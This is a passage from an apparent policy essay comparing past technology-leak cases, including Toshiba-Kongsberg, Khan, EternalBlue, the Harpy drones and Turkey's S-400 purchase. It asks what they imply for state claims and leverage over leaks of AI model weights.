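| Toshiba-Kongsberg, 1987 | Machine tools | No, only CoCom's political rules | Companies | Three-year trade and procurement bans | Stricter export laws in Japan and Norway |
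| Khan's sales, 2004 | Centrifuge technology | None clear for Pakistan | People and companies | Sanctions, mostly years later | Resolution 1540 and a Pakistani export law |
| EternalBlue, 2017 | Hacking tools | None clear | Alleged users of the tools | Public blame, charges, sanctions | Published US rules on software flaws |
| Ding and Google, 2026 | Trade secrets | No international duty found | Chinese companies | Possible asset freezes and banking limits | Too early to tell |
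| Distillation, 2026 | Model outputs, not weights | No | Chinese companies | Accusations and threats | Better defences at US developers |

The table is weaker evidence than it seems that major powers punish companies, adjust access to technology and leave the host state alone. In both 2026 cases the United States was both host and victim, so it had no foreign host to claim against. In the other four, the possible claimant had no clear treaty duty to rely on. Governments may therefore have made no claims because they had no good case, and a binding duty to secure weights might change that. The table also covers only what governments did in public, and they may have complained privately more often.

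The Urenco theft suggests that a treaty duty is not always enough to prompt a claim, since Britain and West Germany could rely on one and still did not claim against their Dutch partner. Canada did claim against the Soviet Union after the Cosmos 954 crash. It had a treaty that made fault irrelevant, debris on its own territory and a modest clean-up bill. A state whose hospitals suffered an attack with a stolen model could have a similar bill, but under present law it would have no such treaty and no debris on its territory.

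Major powers have also punished host governments, not only companies. In the 1990s Israel sold China Harpy drones, which seek out and destroy radar stations. When China sent some back for work in 2004, the United States demanded that Israel not return them. Israel insisted that the technology was its own, but the Pentagon suspended cooperation on several projects, including the F-35 fighter. The pressure worked within about a year. In August 2005 the two governments reached an understanding on Israeli arms exports, and in 2007 Israel passed a new law to control them.

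Turkey resisted similar pressure. The United States removed it from the F-35 programme in July 2019 after it bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles, whose radars might have helped Russia learn to detect the aircraft. In December 2020 the United States also sanctioned the Turkish government's arms procurement agency. Turkey had already paid about $1.4 billion for the aircraft, but still had the missiles years later. The United States took these measures against Turkey to prevent a leak, before any had happened.

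Israel and Turkey fit the rest of the pattern because Washington used access to weapons as leverage instead of making a legal claim. In both cases the government had made or approved the decision, so no private company could take the blame. Khan also worked for his government, but the United States needed Pakistan's cooperation too much to treat the country as it had treated Israel.

Dependence also seems to explain who can use this method. Israel and Turkey wanted American aircraft, and Toshiba wanted American customers. Britain had no comparable pressure to apply when the leaked tools were apparently American, and it had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the United States. A small state that depends on an American laboratory would be in much the same position.
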